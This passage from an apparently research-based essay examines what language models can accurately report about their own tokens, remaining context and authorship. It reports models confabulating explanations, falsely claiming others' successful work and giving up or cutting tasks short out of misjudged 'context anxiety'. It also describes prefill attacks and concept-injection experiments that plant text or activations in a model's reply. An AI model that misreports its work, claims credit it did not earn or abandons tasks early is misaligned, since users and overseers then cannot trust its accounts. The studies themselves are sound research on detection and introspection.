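People have no real equivalent of this, because a reader can copy out an unknown word letter by letter, while a model that receives an untrained token isn't given its letters. An accurate report would have been something like "there is a word here that I can't read". Instead the models confabulated, substituting another word, explaining the string wrongly or, in one case that Rumbelow and Watkins mention, reliably insulting Watkins.

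However, the errors were consistent. A contributor to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), an archived discussion, found that ChatGPT and one of its relatives very reliably answered "distribute", while an earlier relative reliably answered "disperse". The contributor used such answers to work out which base models different assistants were built on. In Lindsey's terms, the answers look grounded but inaccurate, since they seem to have depended on how the model represented the token. An observer could learn more about the model from these false answers than from an accurate but ungrounded self-description.

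OpenAI appears to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after the post appeared. The story is now so widely known that a current model could explain " SolidGoldMagikarp" from its training data alone. A new test would need poorly trained tokens that nobody has written about.

### The same text cut differently

A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows many other ways. An experimenter can bypass the tokenizer and give the model "cat" as "c" + "at", for example, if both pieces are in the vocabulary. The pieces still turn back into the same text.

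Zheng and colleagues tested three assistant models on 20 benchmarks with the text split in unusual ways. When the text was cut at random into smaller pieces than usual, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. When it was cut into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. An unusual split sometimes improved performance. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that tolerance also depends on the language.

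These results show that the split affects what a model does, but not that the model can report the split. The effect also appears in ordinary use. When a prompt ends in the middle of what would normally be one token, the forced cut biases the model's prediction of what comes next. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) concludes that language models learn their tokenizer as well as the language.

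Zheng and colleagues came closer to a report when they investigated why base models handle unusual splits badly. Given a question cut into single characters, a base model produced text like "I aam glade tio hear", though it sometimes still responded to the content of the question. The researchers suspected that the model understood the words but read them as misspelled, and continued in the same style. An assistant model would also read them as misspelled, but it has learned to reply fluently however badly the user writes.

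One experiment tested whether Llama 3.1 could tell how words were cut into tokens, using 500 common English words. When asked to repeat a word that had been cut into single characters, correcting any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the assistant model 92.0%. The models then had to say which of two words was misspelled. The misspelled word was cut normally, while the correctly spelled one was cut into single characters. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the assistant model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

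Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models treat an unusual split as a misspelling. The score alone can't establish this, since a model that detected nothing wrong with either word would also have to guess. The base model's garbled output is better evidence, because it seems to imitate errors that were not in the text. If the researchers are right, the models detected something unusual but classified it as the most similar problem that people write about. The experiment didn't offer the models the correct description, so it doesn't show whether they could have chosen it.

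### Knowing about tokenizers and noticing a split

Questions about tokens differ a great deal in what a model needs in order to answer them.

| Question to the model | What is enough for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Do you read letters or tokens? | Any textbook on language models |
| About how many tokens are in this page? | The length of the page and a rule of thumb |
| How does your tokenizer normally cut "strawberry"? | A published vocabulary, or experience of the word in training |
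| Did "strawberry" arrive just now as str + aw + berry or as str + a + w + berry? | Information about the tokens received on this occasion |

Correct answers to the first three questions could instead come from textbook knowledge or something like it. The last question is the basis of a two-split test. On each trial, the experimenter presents the same string under one of two splits, chosen at random, and asks the model which split it received. Because the visible text is always the same, a model that relies on what it knows about its tokenizer will name the normal split whichever one it received, and its likelihood ratio will be 1.

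It is better to test a model on two unusual splits with the same number of pieces, such as c + at and ca + t. If one split were normal, the model could succeed by detecting that something is odd, as the Llama models may have done, without any information about where the cuts fell. The model should also answer without first repeating the word. Zheng and colleagues found that models write their own text with normal splits even after reading unusual ones, so repeating "cat" would add a normally split copy alongside the original.

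A search found no study that has run this test. The closest is the misspelling experiment. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) compares the same word as one token and as several, using 8,933 English words and Llama 2-7B, but it examines the model's activations and does not ask the model anything. It studies how a model reassembles the meaning of a split word from its pieces. This process is one reason a model might fail the two-split test, because if the later layers work mostly with the reassembled word, they may keep little information about where the cuts were. Some trace could still survive, since a word in three pieces takes up three columns in the network instead of one.

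If a model failed, an experimenter could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find out whether the information was missing or just not reported. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a probe in a related experiment in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered the activations of OLMo 3 32B at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in pretraining, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The information was available long before the model could report it. A similar gap in the two-split test would mean that the model's activations contained information about the cuts but the model did not use it in its answers.

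Success would not necessarily count as introspection, because the tokens are the model's input and noticing the cuts between them may be more like seeing. Singh and colleagues require that the correct answer be hard to work out from the input alone. The two-split test meets this requirement if "input" means the visible text, which gives no clue to the cuts, but not if it means the sequence of tokens, which is itself the answer. Either way, the model would be accurately reporting something that no human reader of the same text could detect.

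## Does a model know how much of its context window is left?

To report how much of its context window is left, a model needs to know how many tokens the conversation has used and how many the window can hold. The limit depends on the software that runs the model. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of a million tokens on Anthropic's own service and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. A conversation of 180,000 tokens would therefore leave 820,000 tokens free on Anthropic's service and 20,000 on Foundry. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive, so the window never runs out.

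Humans don't have context windows, so having little context left is a machine-specific state. A model's report of its remaining context could come from a counter the developer puts in the prompt, an estimate of the visible conversation's length, or an internal signal of the model's position in the text. Anyone who reads the conversation can read the counter or estimate the length, so only a report that depends on an internal signal would meet Lindsey's requirement of internality.

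### How position enters the computation

Attention compares queries with keys, and this comparison doesn't depend on the tokens' positions unless the developer adds that information. Most open models add it with rotary encoding. The network divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some arrows turn quickly from one token to the next and others very slowly, like the second hand and the hour hand of a clock.

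Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, set out the consequence. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, then for a query q at position m and a key k at position n,

R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

The positions affect the score only through the difference n − m, so the same query and key match equally well at positions 50 and 30 and at positions 100,050 and 100,030. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out that a rotated query does depend on its absolute position, but that this dependence cancels when the network multiplies it by a rotated key. Rotary encoding thus directly gives a model the distances between tokens, but not a running count of them.

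A model can still estimate how far into the text it is. One clue is the distance back to the first token. Another is that attention weights always add up to 1, so each token's share tends to shrink as the text grows. If an attention component weighted all tokens equally, the first token's share would be 1/10 at the tenth token and 1/1,000 at the thousandth. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that even a model with no position encoding can recover absolute positions in its first layer, because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. But the clue from attention weights soon becomes faint. With equal weighting, the first token's share falls by nearly a hundredth between the tenth token and the eleventh, but by only about a millionth between the thousandth and the next.

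Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position adds to relative distance in predicting a model's attention scores. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, absolute position explained a further 30% of the variation at the first five tokens, about 3% by the twentieth and 0.3% after the two-hundredth. Models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed the same decline.

Position information is even less precise over longer distances. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, only the slowly turning arrows still matter beyond a few thousand tokens. The models match a distant token by its content and rough region, so they can still find it when the software presents it at a different position. This is enough to look up an earlier passage, but it gives little reason to expect an exact count of tokens.

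### Counters in the prompt

Anthropic advertised Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 as having "built-in context awareness". The developer guide shows that this feature works through text, although the name suggests an internal sense. The software inserts a line with the total token budget when a conversation starts. After each tool call, in which the model runs a program or a search, the software adds a line with the tokens used and remaining. In Anthropic's example, the model has used 35,000 of a million tokens and has 965,000 left. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have the same feature.

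Anthropic trained these models to use the figures instead of guessing, and compares a model without them to a cooking-show contestant without a clock. The comparison fits because a contestant with a clock knows the time by looking at it. A model that repeats the counter's figure reports accurately, and its report depends on the real state because the software counts the actual tokens. But the model receives this information as text, so the report lacks internality.

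Later models have a related feature, which Anthropic launched in public beta with Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Task budgets*, the developer sets an advisory number of tokens for a whole task, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results. The server then inserts a running countdown into the conversation. The feature also works with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists it for that model too.

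A task budget is separate from the context window. A model with a budget of 64,000 tokens could use it all and still have more than 900,000 tokens free in a million-token window. A report of "tokens left" is ambiguous unless it specifies which limit. When a task continues from an earlier request, the developer can supply the number of tokens remaining in the budget. An experimenter could supply a false number and see whether the model's reports match it.

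### Cognition's "context anxiety"

The best-known account of a model misjudging how much of its context window is left comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Devin is the company's coding agent, which uses a language model to plan and carry out programming work. The account is Cognition's uncontrolled observation of its own product, and it gives no error sizes or comparison.

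Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its progress and wrap up its work as it approached its context limit. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room left, which Cognition called "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop this, so the company added reminders at the end as well. In Cognition's tests, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave these wrong estimates very precisely.

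Cognition stopped the model from hurrying by enabling the version with a million-token window and capping actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model was just as far into its conversations as before, so an internal signal of position can't explain the improvement. A larger stated budget could explain it, though Cognition does not mention what budget the model received.

The wrong estimates are harder to explain. A counter that had not updated recently would show too much room, but the model reported too little. The model may have been adding its own guesses to the counter's figures. A precise estimate is not evidence that the model measured anything, since a language model can write "23,417 tokens" as easily as "about 20,000".

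### A controlled study with a puzzle

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested for context anxiety with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers knew how long each answer had to be. Six models had to write out every move for puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, which gave 1,585 usable attempts. Judge models then searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write.

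Attempts with such statements were 15 percentage points less accurate, after adjusting for the model and the size of the puzzle. Correct answers with such statements took about 2,300 more tokens, an increase of 54%. Giving up over length accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's, even though Sonnet 4.5 was the model that had prompted Cognition's remark. In a sample of 50 attempts that people had labelled, the judges missed 20% of the attempts with such statements and wrongly flagged 21% of the others.

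The researchers also showed each model its finished solution and asked how many tokens it contained. The estimates were about 24% too high after worried attempts and 19% too low after the rest. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up partly because they overestimate how many tokens a task will take. This inference is weak because the models made their estimates only after finishing. A model that gives up may leave a short answer, and if models tend to overestimate the length of short texts, the same difference would appear even if overestimation didn't cause them to give up.

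Some of the worries also seem to have been justified. By the paper's own figures, a move takes about 25 tokens in Claude's tokenizer, so the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle would need about 102,000 tokens. The two Claude models had an output limit of 64,000. A Claude model that declined to write out the answer because it would not fit was apparently right. (The paper also credits Sonnet 4.5 with solving 2% of these puzzles, so one of the figures may be off.)

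A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, gives the clearest evidence that the worried statements did not track the available room. On seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves and fewer than 2,000 tokens, the judges detected worry in 63% of its attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on successful solutions to puzzles of other sizes, leaving out any that contained such worries. The rate fell to 34% though the puzzles were no shorter, so the statements must have depended heavily on something other than the available room.

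### Estimating length from the text

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 50 inputs of varying lengths and asked how many tokens were in the context. On longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave particular values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. The researchers suspect that the models had picked these up from examples of token counting in their training. If so, the models were imitating those examples rather than measuring the context.

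GPT-5.4 came closest to the true counts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. In a window of known size, a low guess overstates the room left, whereas Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 understate it. The two findings don't conflict, because the models and set-ups differed, but they give no reason to expect a constant bias that a user could correct for.

Shao and colleagues also tried stating the token count a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input. This improved the estimates, especially when the count came late. We would expect this if a model starts from the stated number and guesses only the remainder.

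Models also miscount shorter texts. In the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from words and characters, most models counted less accurately as the text grew. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 started well and then declined steadily, while OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate on texts of up to about 250 words, a tiny fraction of a modern context window.

### Signals inside the network

A model's activations might represent length more accurately than its answers suggest. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate the length of an answer from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. At the answer's last token, the probes were accurate from the second layer onward. At its first token, there was almost no sign of the eventual length before about the tenth layer, where some indication of it appeared. Information about how much the model has written therefore seems to be available early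 in the network, while a forecast of how much it will write takes more processing.

The same model was poor at writing to a requested length. Its deviation score on one benchmark was 31.0, where zero is perfect. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 10.8 by rewarding answers of the right length while training the model to count the words in its own answers. Training only in counting made little difference to the other models they report. For example, the length score of a small Llama model went from 40.9 to 40.7. A model can evidently contain information about length, and even learn to report it, without using it to control what it writes.

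These answers were at most 4,000 words long, and their length was measured in words rather than tokens. The results show that a poor report of length is not evidence that the network has stopped tracking it, but they don't establish that the signal stays accurate over 180,000 tokens.

A second set of probes, from *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), predicts how many tokens remain in a model's reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics problems, the probe was off by an average of 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. A similar probe, used before the model had written anything, was off by 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median. Simple features of the question's wording accounted for about half of this second probe's improvement over the median.

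The estimate could also rise partway through an answer. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", as models often do before correcting themselves, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens across 55 cases. It hardly changed at comparable points without the word. The probe may have responded to the word itself rather than to an expectation of more work, since the researchers did not separate the two.

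Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's pattern to Llama's activations, which changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the direction and strength. They did not compare this with adding a random pattern, and they leave open whether the model normally uses the signal.

The signal is about where the model will end its answer, which need not depend on where the context window ends. The researchers excluded every answer that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, so their data contain no example of a model running out of room. They also did not ask the models to report what the probes had found.

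### A report of "about 20,000 tokens left"

Suppose a conversation has used 180,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window, and the model reports about 20,000 left. The table shows what the model would have reported if it had used other figures. The percentages are the average errors from the puzzle study. They were measured on much shorter texts and are only for illustration.

| Basis of the report | Tokens used, according to the model | Room the model would report |
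|---|---|---|
| An accurate counter | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| An estimate 24% too high | 223,200 | None, with the window overfull by 23,200 |
| An estimate 19% too low | 145,800 | 54,200 |
| An exact count, but a supposed window of a million | 180,000 | 820,000 |

If the prompt contains a counter, a model's report of how many tokens it has left shows that it can read the counter, and perhaps subtract what it has written since the last update. Changing the counter to a false number, such as 120,000, would test this. If the model then reported 120,000 tokens left, its report would depend on the counter and not on how many tokens were actually left.

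Without a counter, the same report would be more impressive. To get within 5,000 tokens of the right answer, the model would have to know the window's size and estimate the tokens used to within 3%. But one correct answer would prove little, since a user who asks how much room is left has probably noticed that the conversation is long, and 20,000 is a natural guess. Stronger evidence would require the model to be right at many lengths, including early in a conversation. None of these studies shows a model doing that.

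Even then, the model might be estimating from the visible text. An experimenter could check this using the unusual splits from the tokenizer experiments. The model would get the same long document twice, once with normal tokens and once split into single characters, with no counter in either case. The second version would take up several times as much of the window. A model that estimates from the visible text would report the same amount of space left both times, while one that tracks its tokens would report much less for the second version.

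The experimenter could also keep the tokens the same and change only their position numbers, leaving a gap of 100,000 after the first token. This would make the model report a longer conversation only if it estimates length by distance from the start. The new report would be wrong, since the window would be no fuller than before, but it would show that the model was using an internal signal that is not available from the visible text.

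## How well can a model tell that someone else wrote part of its reply?

A model always receives its text as tokens, but only some of its replies contain a prefill, which is text that someone else inserted. An experimenter can therefore compare what the model reports with and without one. A misquoted person can usually remember saying something else, but a model has only the transcript, where inserted words carry the same label as its own.

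If someone prefilled part of a model's reply with exactly the words the model would have written, its activations would be the same as if it had written them. So a model can detect a prefill only if the words differ from what it would probably have written.

### Inserting an opinion the model does not hold

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, needed text that a model would be unlikely to write but would have no special reason to reject. A model that disowns a plan to take over the world may be reacting to the plan itself rather than to who wrote it. They therefore used trivial choices, such as tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 distinct questions and reworded each one seven times. The researchers kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

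They then inserted text that argued for or against the model's preference, in one of three places:

- **The reasoning.** The reply begins with a few sentences of thinking that stop in mid-sentence. Outsiders cannot write into Claude's hidden reasoning, so Claude received this text in its visible reply, after a tag that marks thinking.
- **The start of the answer.** The first 25 words or so commit to one option and then break off.
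- **An earlier reply.** A complete answer appears in the conversation history, and the user then asks for one final choice.

In the main experiment, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, in a separate conversation where it had instructions to argue for one side. After the model finished its reply, the researchers explained what a prefill attack is and asked whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first. "Not me" was still the correct answer for the inserted text, because the model had not produced those words in the current conversation.

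When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 34% of trials with inserted reasoning, 35% with an inserted opening and 9% with an inserted earlier reply. It never gave that answer about an unaltered reply.

Wang and colleagues summarize such results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of altered replies that the model disowns and the share of unaltered replies that it claims. For inserted openings, this is (35% + 100%) / 2, or 67.5%. For earlier replies, it is (9% + 100%) / 2, or 54.5%. A model that always answered "me" would score (0% + 100%) / 2, or 50%, however many replies were altered, but its ordinary accuracy would be 90% if nine in ten replies were unaltered.

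Balanced accuracy understates how reliable Opus 4.5 is when it disowns a reply. A model that disowned 85% of altered replies and 50% of unaltered ones would also score 67.5%, but its "not me" would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Opus 4.5 had no false positives. If each place had about 650 unaltered trials, matching the number of altered ones, its true false positive rate is probably below 0.5%. The likelihood ratio would then be at least 70 for inserted openings and 18 for earlier replies. Opus 4.5 misses most prefills, but when it reports one in this test, it is almost certainly right.

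Other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "not me" for 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, with a few false positives. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3, almost never answered "not me". Each model had its own set of questions, so small differences between models mean little.

Accuracy also fell for all three places when the question did not mention prefill attacks. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing thoughts rose from 72% (a figure from a separate comparison of wordings) to 96%. The 35% is therefore a result for one quick question, and the model can do better.

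### Disowning the text and drifting back from it

A model can also react to a prefill by abandoning the opinion in it, which Wang and colleagues call resistance. In one trial, they inserted an earlier reply in which Opus 4.5 appeared to prefer a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. When asked for a final choice, the model picked the wildflowers and explained that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued". It then claimed the whole conversation as its own. This explanation was a confabulation, because the model gave a motive for an answer it had not written.

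The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did each of these things when the text opposed its preference. The two middle columns are from the paper, and the outer two are approximate because they were calculated by subtraction.

| Place of the inserted text | "Not me", and reverts | "Not me", but goes along | "Me", but reverts | "Me", and goes along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
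| Start of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier reply | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

When someone else's text was inserted at the start of its reply, Opus 4.5 usually continued in the same direction, even when it later denied writing that text. When the text was in an earlier reply, the model far more often went back to its own preference and still said it had written the text.

Across all models, places and directions, the correlation between balanced accuracy and the rate of reverting was 0.08, close to zero. This figure compares average rates, so it does not rule out a connection within individual replies. In the table, Opus 4.5 had reverted in about two-thirds of the replies whose inserted reasoning it disowned, but in under two-fifths of those whose inserted reasoning it claimed. One likely reason is that the question about authorship came last, when a reply that had reverted already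 contained a visible contradiction. In one case, Opus 4.5 noticed that its supposed reasoning favoured saltwater while its answer was freshwater, and concluded that somebody had tampered with the reasoning.

Detection and resistance also depend on different features of the text. To separate style from opinion, the researchers had other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, rephrasing multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 72%. Inserted text that opposed the model's preference multiplied those odds by only 1.7 compared with text that agreed with it. Opposition multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while rephrasing had no consistent effect on resistance. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, because its detection depended on the opinion, not the style.

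Resistance probably needs no information about who wrote the text. A model that reliably prefers tea will tend to choose tea whoever wrote the first sentence of its reply. Consistent with this, resistance rose with the number of rewordings on which Opus 4.5 had given the same answer, while detection stayed flat. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of opposing thoughts on ethical questions and questions about its own ambitions, compared with 49% on trivial ones, but its balanced accuracy at detection was lower, at 53% compared with 67%. It objected that the question was loaded or that it had been overthinking, but almost never that someone else had written the words. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, similarly found that a Llama model uses different mechanisms to report a prefill and to react to one silently.

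### Style as the main clue

Style can greatly affect whether a model recognizes that someone else wrote part of its reply. Wang and colleagues rewrote the inserted text in three deliberately absurd styles: pirate dialect, capitals with exclamation marks, and cutesy internet speech full of "uwu". Opus 4.5 said it had not written between 88% and 93% of the text in each style. Gemma 3 27B, which had hardly ever answered "not me" before, did so for 1% of the text in capitals and 96% of the cutesy text. The researchers warn that such text may also lead a model to role-play, so these rates are not comparable with the main results.

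The researchers also tried making the inserted text more like the model's natural writing by showing the model five of its own ordinary replies to imitate before it wrote each insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%.

This is the most informative result in the study, because somebody had still inserted the words in all of these trials. The models' answers therefore track a mismatch between the text and their usual writing. Insertion often produces such a mismatch, which is why "not me" was so reliable in the main experiment, but a careful imitator can insert text without creating one. The result does not show how the models detect the mismatch. They might compare the visible style with what they have learned about their own, or use some internal trace of how unlikely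 the words were under their own predictions, and better imitation would weaken both signals.

When Opus 4.5 was allowed to reason, it explained its verdicts, and another Claude model sorted 2,322 of these explanations by the clues they mentioned. For inserted reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned an odd structure, almost always the visible thinking tag. For inserted openings, 77% mentioned a voice that did not sound like Opus, and 57% mentioned content it would not write. For earlier replies, 69% mentioned voice and 50% mentioned a contradiction. Anyone with the transcript and some familiarity with Claude could use all of these clues.

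However, Opus 4.5's explanations may not be the real basis of its verdicts. The unaltered replies printed in the paper for the reasoning condition also contain the thinking tag. If the other unaltered replies did too, the tag can't explain why Opus 4.5 disowned only altered ones. In another case, it disowned a stated preference for chewy gummies, saying that it has no taste experiences. Yet one of its unaltered replies recommends a ceramic mug partly for "the way it feels in your hands". Opus 4.5 does write as if it had senses, so its account of what it would never write is an unreliable self-report.

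### Success, hidden tags and the choice of dataset

Wang and colleagues then tested long transcripts instead of single opinions. Six models each fixed software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, carried out harmless office-style tasks as agents, and chatted about everyday topics. The researchers showed each model its own transcripts and those of the other models, and asked who had written the assistant's side. The table gives balanced accuracy for five of the six models when the question was worded most plainly.

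| Model | Bug fixing | Agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 50% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 53% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 did well on bug fixing and was at chance on the rest, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. A general ability to recognize one's own work should not vary this much. The wording mattered here too. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason about a possible prefill attack lowered its accuracy on bug fixing to 52%, although reasoning had helped it with the trivial preferences.

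Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 made some errors because they were more likely to claim a bug-fixing transcript as their own if the fix had worked. When Gemini was shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." It had no such memory, since a different model had done the work. The answer resembles the way people talk about achievements they would like to claim, and a model could produce it from human writing alone. A model that claims good work and disowns bad work will sometimes be right, even though its answers depend on the quality of the work rather than on who wrote it.

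Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias. It disowned nearly all the bug-fixing transcripts, including most of its own successful ones, so its balanced accuracy was near 50% even though many of its "not me" answers were correct. Such a bias could also explain why Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had begun to do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus 4.5 had written, so they couldn't measure how often it would have disowned those.

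Inspect, the software that ran these tests, accidentally attached a tag of encoded data to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from a file. The tag did not appear in the viewer where people read the transcripts, but other models received it as part of the text. Opus 4.5 sometimes gave the tag as its reason for answering "not me", explaining that it would not put hidden tracking data in its replies. When the researchers removed the tags, what they call Opus 4.5's attribution rate fell from 34% to 10% on chats but rose by about four transcripts out of 47 on bug fixing.

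A report based on such a tag is accurate and grounded but lacks internality. The tags also show how easily an experimenter can overlook a clue in the text the model receives.

### Without being asked

Models rarely mention inserted text unless somebody asks. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections, replaced one assistant reply in each with text from another source, and had 14 models simply continue. For every model, fewer than 1% of continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation, a passage about a programming tool interrupted a discussion of Holocaust denial, and Claude Sonnet 4 continued as if the passage were not there. In *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post, four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues) called models' ability to detect inserted text shallow and inconsistent.

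*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", whenever a model wrote it, then letting the model continue. Some models remarked on the odd word in nearly half of their replies, others in only 1%. Models said that one word had replaced another in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. They more often blamed a typo, the user or themselves. One model, whose "the" had been replaced with "rowboat", apologized and wrote, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead".

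The test makes accurate reports difficult because the software also corrupts any sentence in which the model tries to explain what happened. Cetoli found that the words after a swap were harder for all 19 models to predict, and takes this as a sign that they register the interference internally. But an odd word makes the next words harder to predict whoever wrote it. The apologies are more informative, because people often apologize for slips of the tongue, and the models followed that pattern for a slip they had not made.

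### Could an outside reader do as well?

Wang and colleagues also used the same 198 conversations to ask the models directly how likely it was that a particular reply came from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given one replacement reply and one original, it would rate the replacement as more likely to have come from another source about 80% of the time. But the original replies came from public collections, so Opus 4.6 had not written those either.

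In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers took a casual conversation about crime near an address in Virginia and replaced one short reply with a formal list by GPT-4o-mini. Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 85% and cited the sudden change in tone. A human reader could have reached the same conclusion from that change.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested more directly whether models are better at detecting changes to their own reasoning. They gave four open models altered written reasoning, either the model's own or a different model's, and asked whether anyone had changed it. Detection was only modestly better than chance, and no model was significantly better with its own reasoning. When told that somebody had added a step that was wrong for the problem, the models located it 43% to 90% of the time.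 They almost never located a step that somebody had paraphrased or removed. We would expect these results from readers looking for something out of place.

These results weaken the argument from machine-specific states in the case of prefills. An answer of "not me" from Opus 4.5 is strong evidence that somebody inserted text. But premise 4 fails wherever the style, a contradiction or a stray tag reveals the insertion, and at least some of the correct reports rest on such clues, though the studies do not show that all of them do. To test this, an experimenter could give another equally capable model Opus 4.5's transcripts and many samples of Opus 4.5's writing, then ask it which replies contain inserted text. If Opus 4.5 still did better, it would have to be using something that the other model lacked.

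## What does a model consult when it disowns words it did not write?

A model may have access to its earlier predictions of its own next words, which are held in its activations and do not appear in the transcript. When a user asks whether it meant to write something, the model could compare its reply with those predictions. It could also infer from the conversation alone what it would probably have written. Both methods can give the right answer, so an experimenter has to tell them apart by changing the earlier activations without changing the text.

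### Putting "bread" in the reply

Lindsey tested this with Claude Opus 4.1 and several other Claude models. The experimenter shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", asks what word it thinks of, and fills in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. The models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

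In the main condition, Lindsey also used concept injection to add a pattern for "bread" to the activations. The pattern was the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, minus the average for 100 other words. The injection covered only the tokens of the sentence before the reply. Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept "bread" as intentional, though the text of the conversation had not changed.

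Lindsey calls this injection retroactive. That puzzled a reader in an online discussion of the paper, since a model seems to start afresh at every turn. Another reader explained that the experimenter interferes with the model's reading of the conversation, which changes the activations that its answer draws on. The "intention" here is whatever word the model predicts at that point in the conversation, even though the experimenter never let the model write it.

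The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer disowned the word. Lindsey compared the share of disowned words in three conditions: no injection, an injection that matched the word in the reply, and an injection of a different random word, which tested whether any disturbance would make the model less inclined to apologize. The matching injection reduced the share significantly within a range of layers, with the largest effect slightly over halfway up the network. To compare models, Lindsey measured how far the matching injection brought the share below the lower of the other two. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

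A further control moved the injection to the user's follow-up question, after "bread" had already appeared, and this did not have a similar effect. The concept therefore had to be present before the word for the model to accept "bread", rather than merely active while the model answered.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With 50 pairs, each measured rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. The comparison between models also uses each model's best result across many layers and five injection strengths, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Lindsey used only one or a few wordings in each experiment and expects the results to depend on them.

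When Opus 4.1 accepted the inserted word, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. It gave the reason confidently in one of the two printed examples, but in the other, the "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. The model's claim that it had meant the word depended on its altered activations, but in the same self-report it confabulated an explanation of how it had arrived at the word.

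### An intention or an expectation?

Somebody else had chosen the word in every trial, so "I meant to say it" was false as a claim about who wrote it, but it matched the prediction that the injection had created. In Lindsey's terms, the report is grounded in the model's stored prediction, not in the word's actual origin. It also has internality, because the text was the same in all conditions and could not have made the reports differ.

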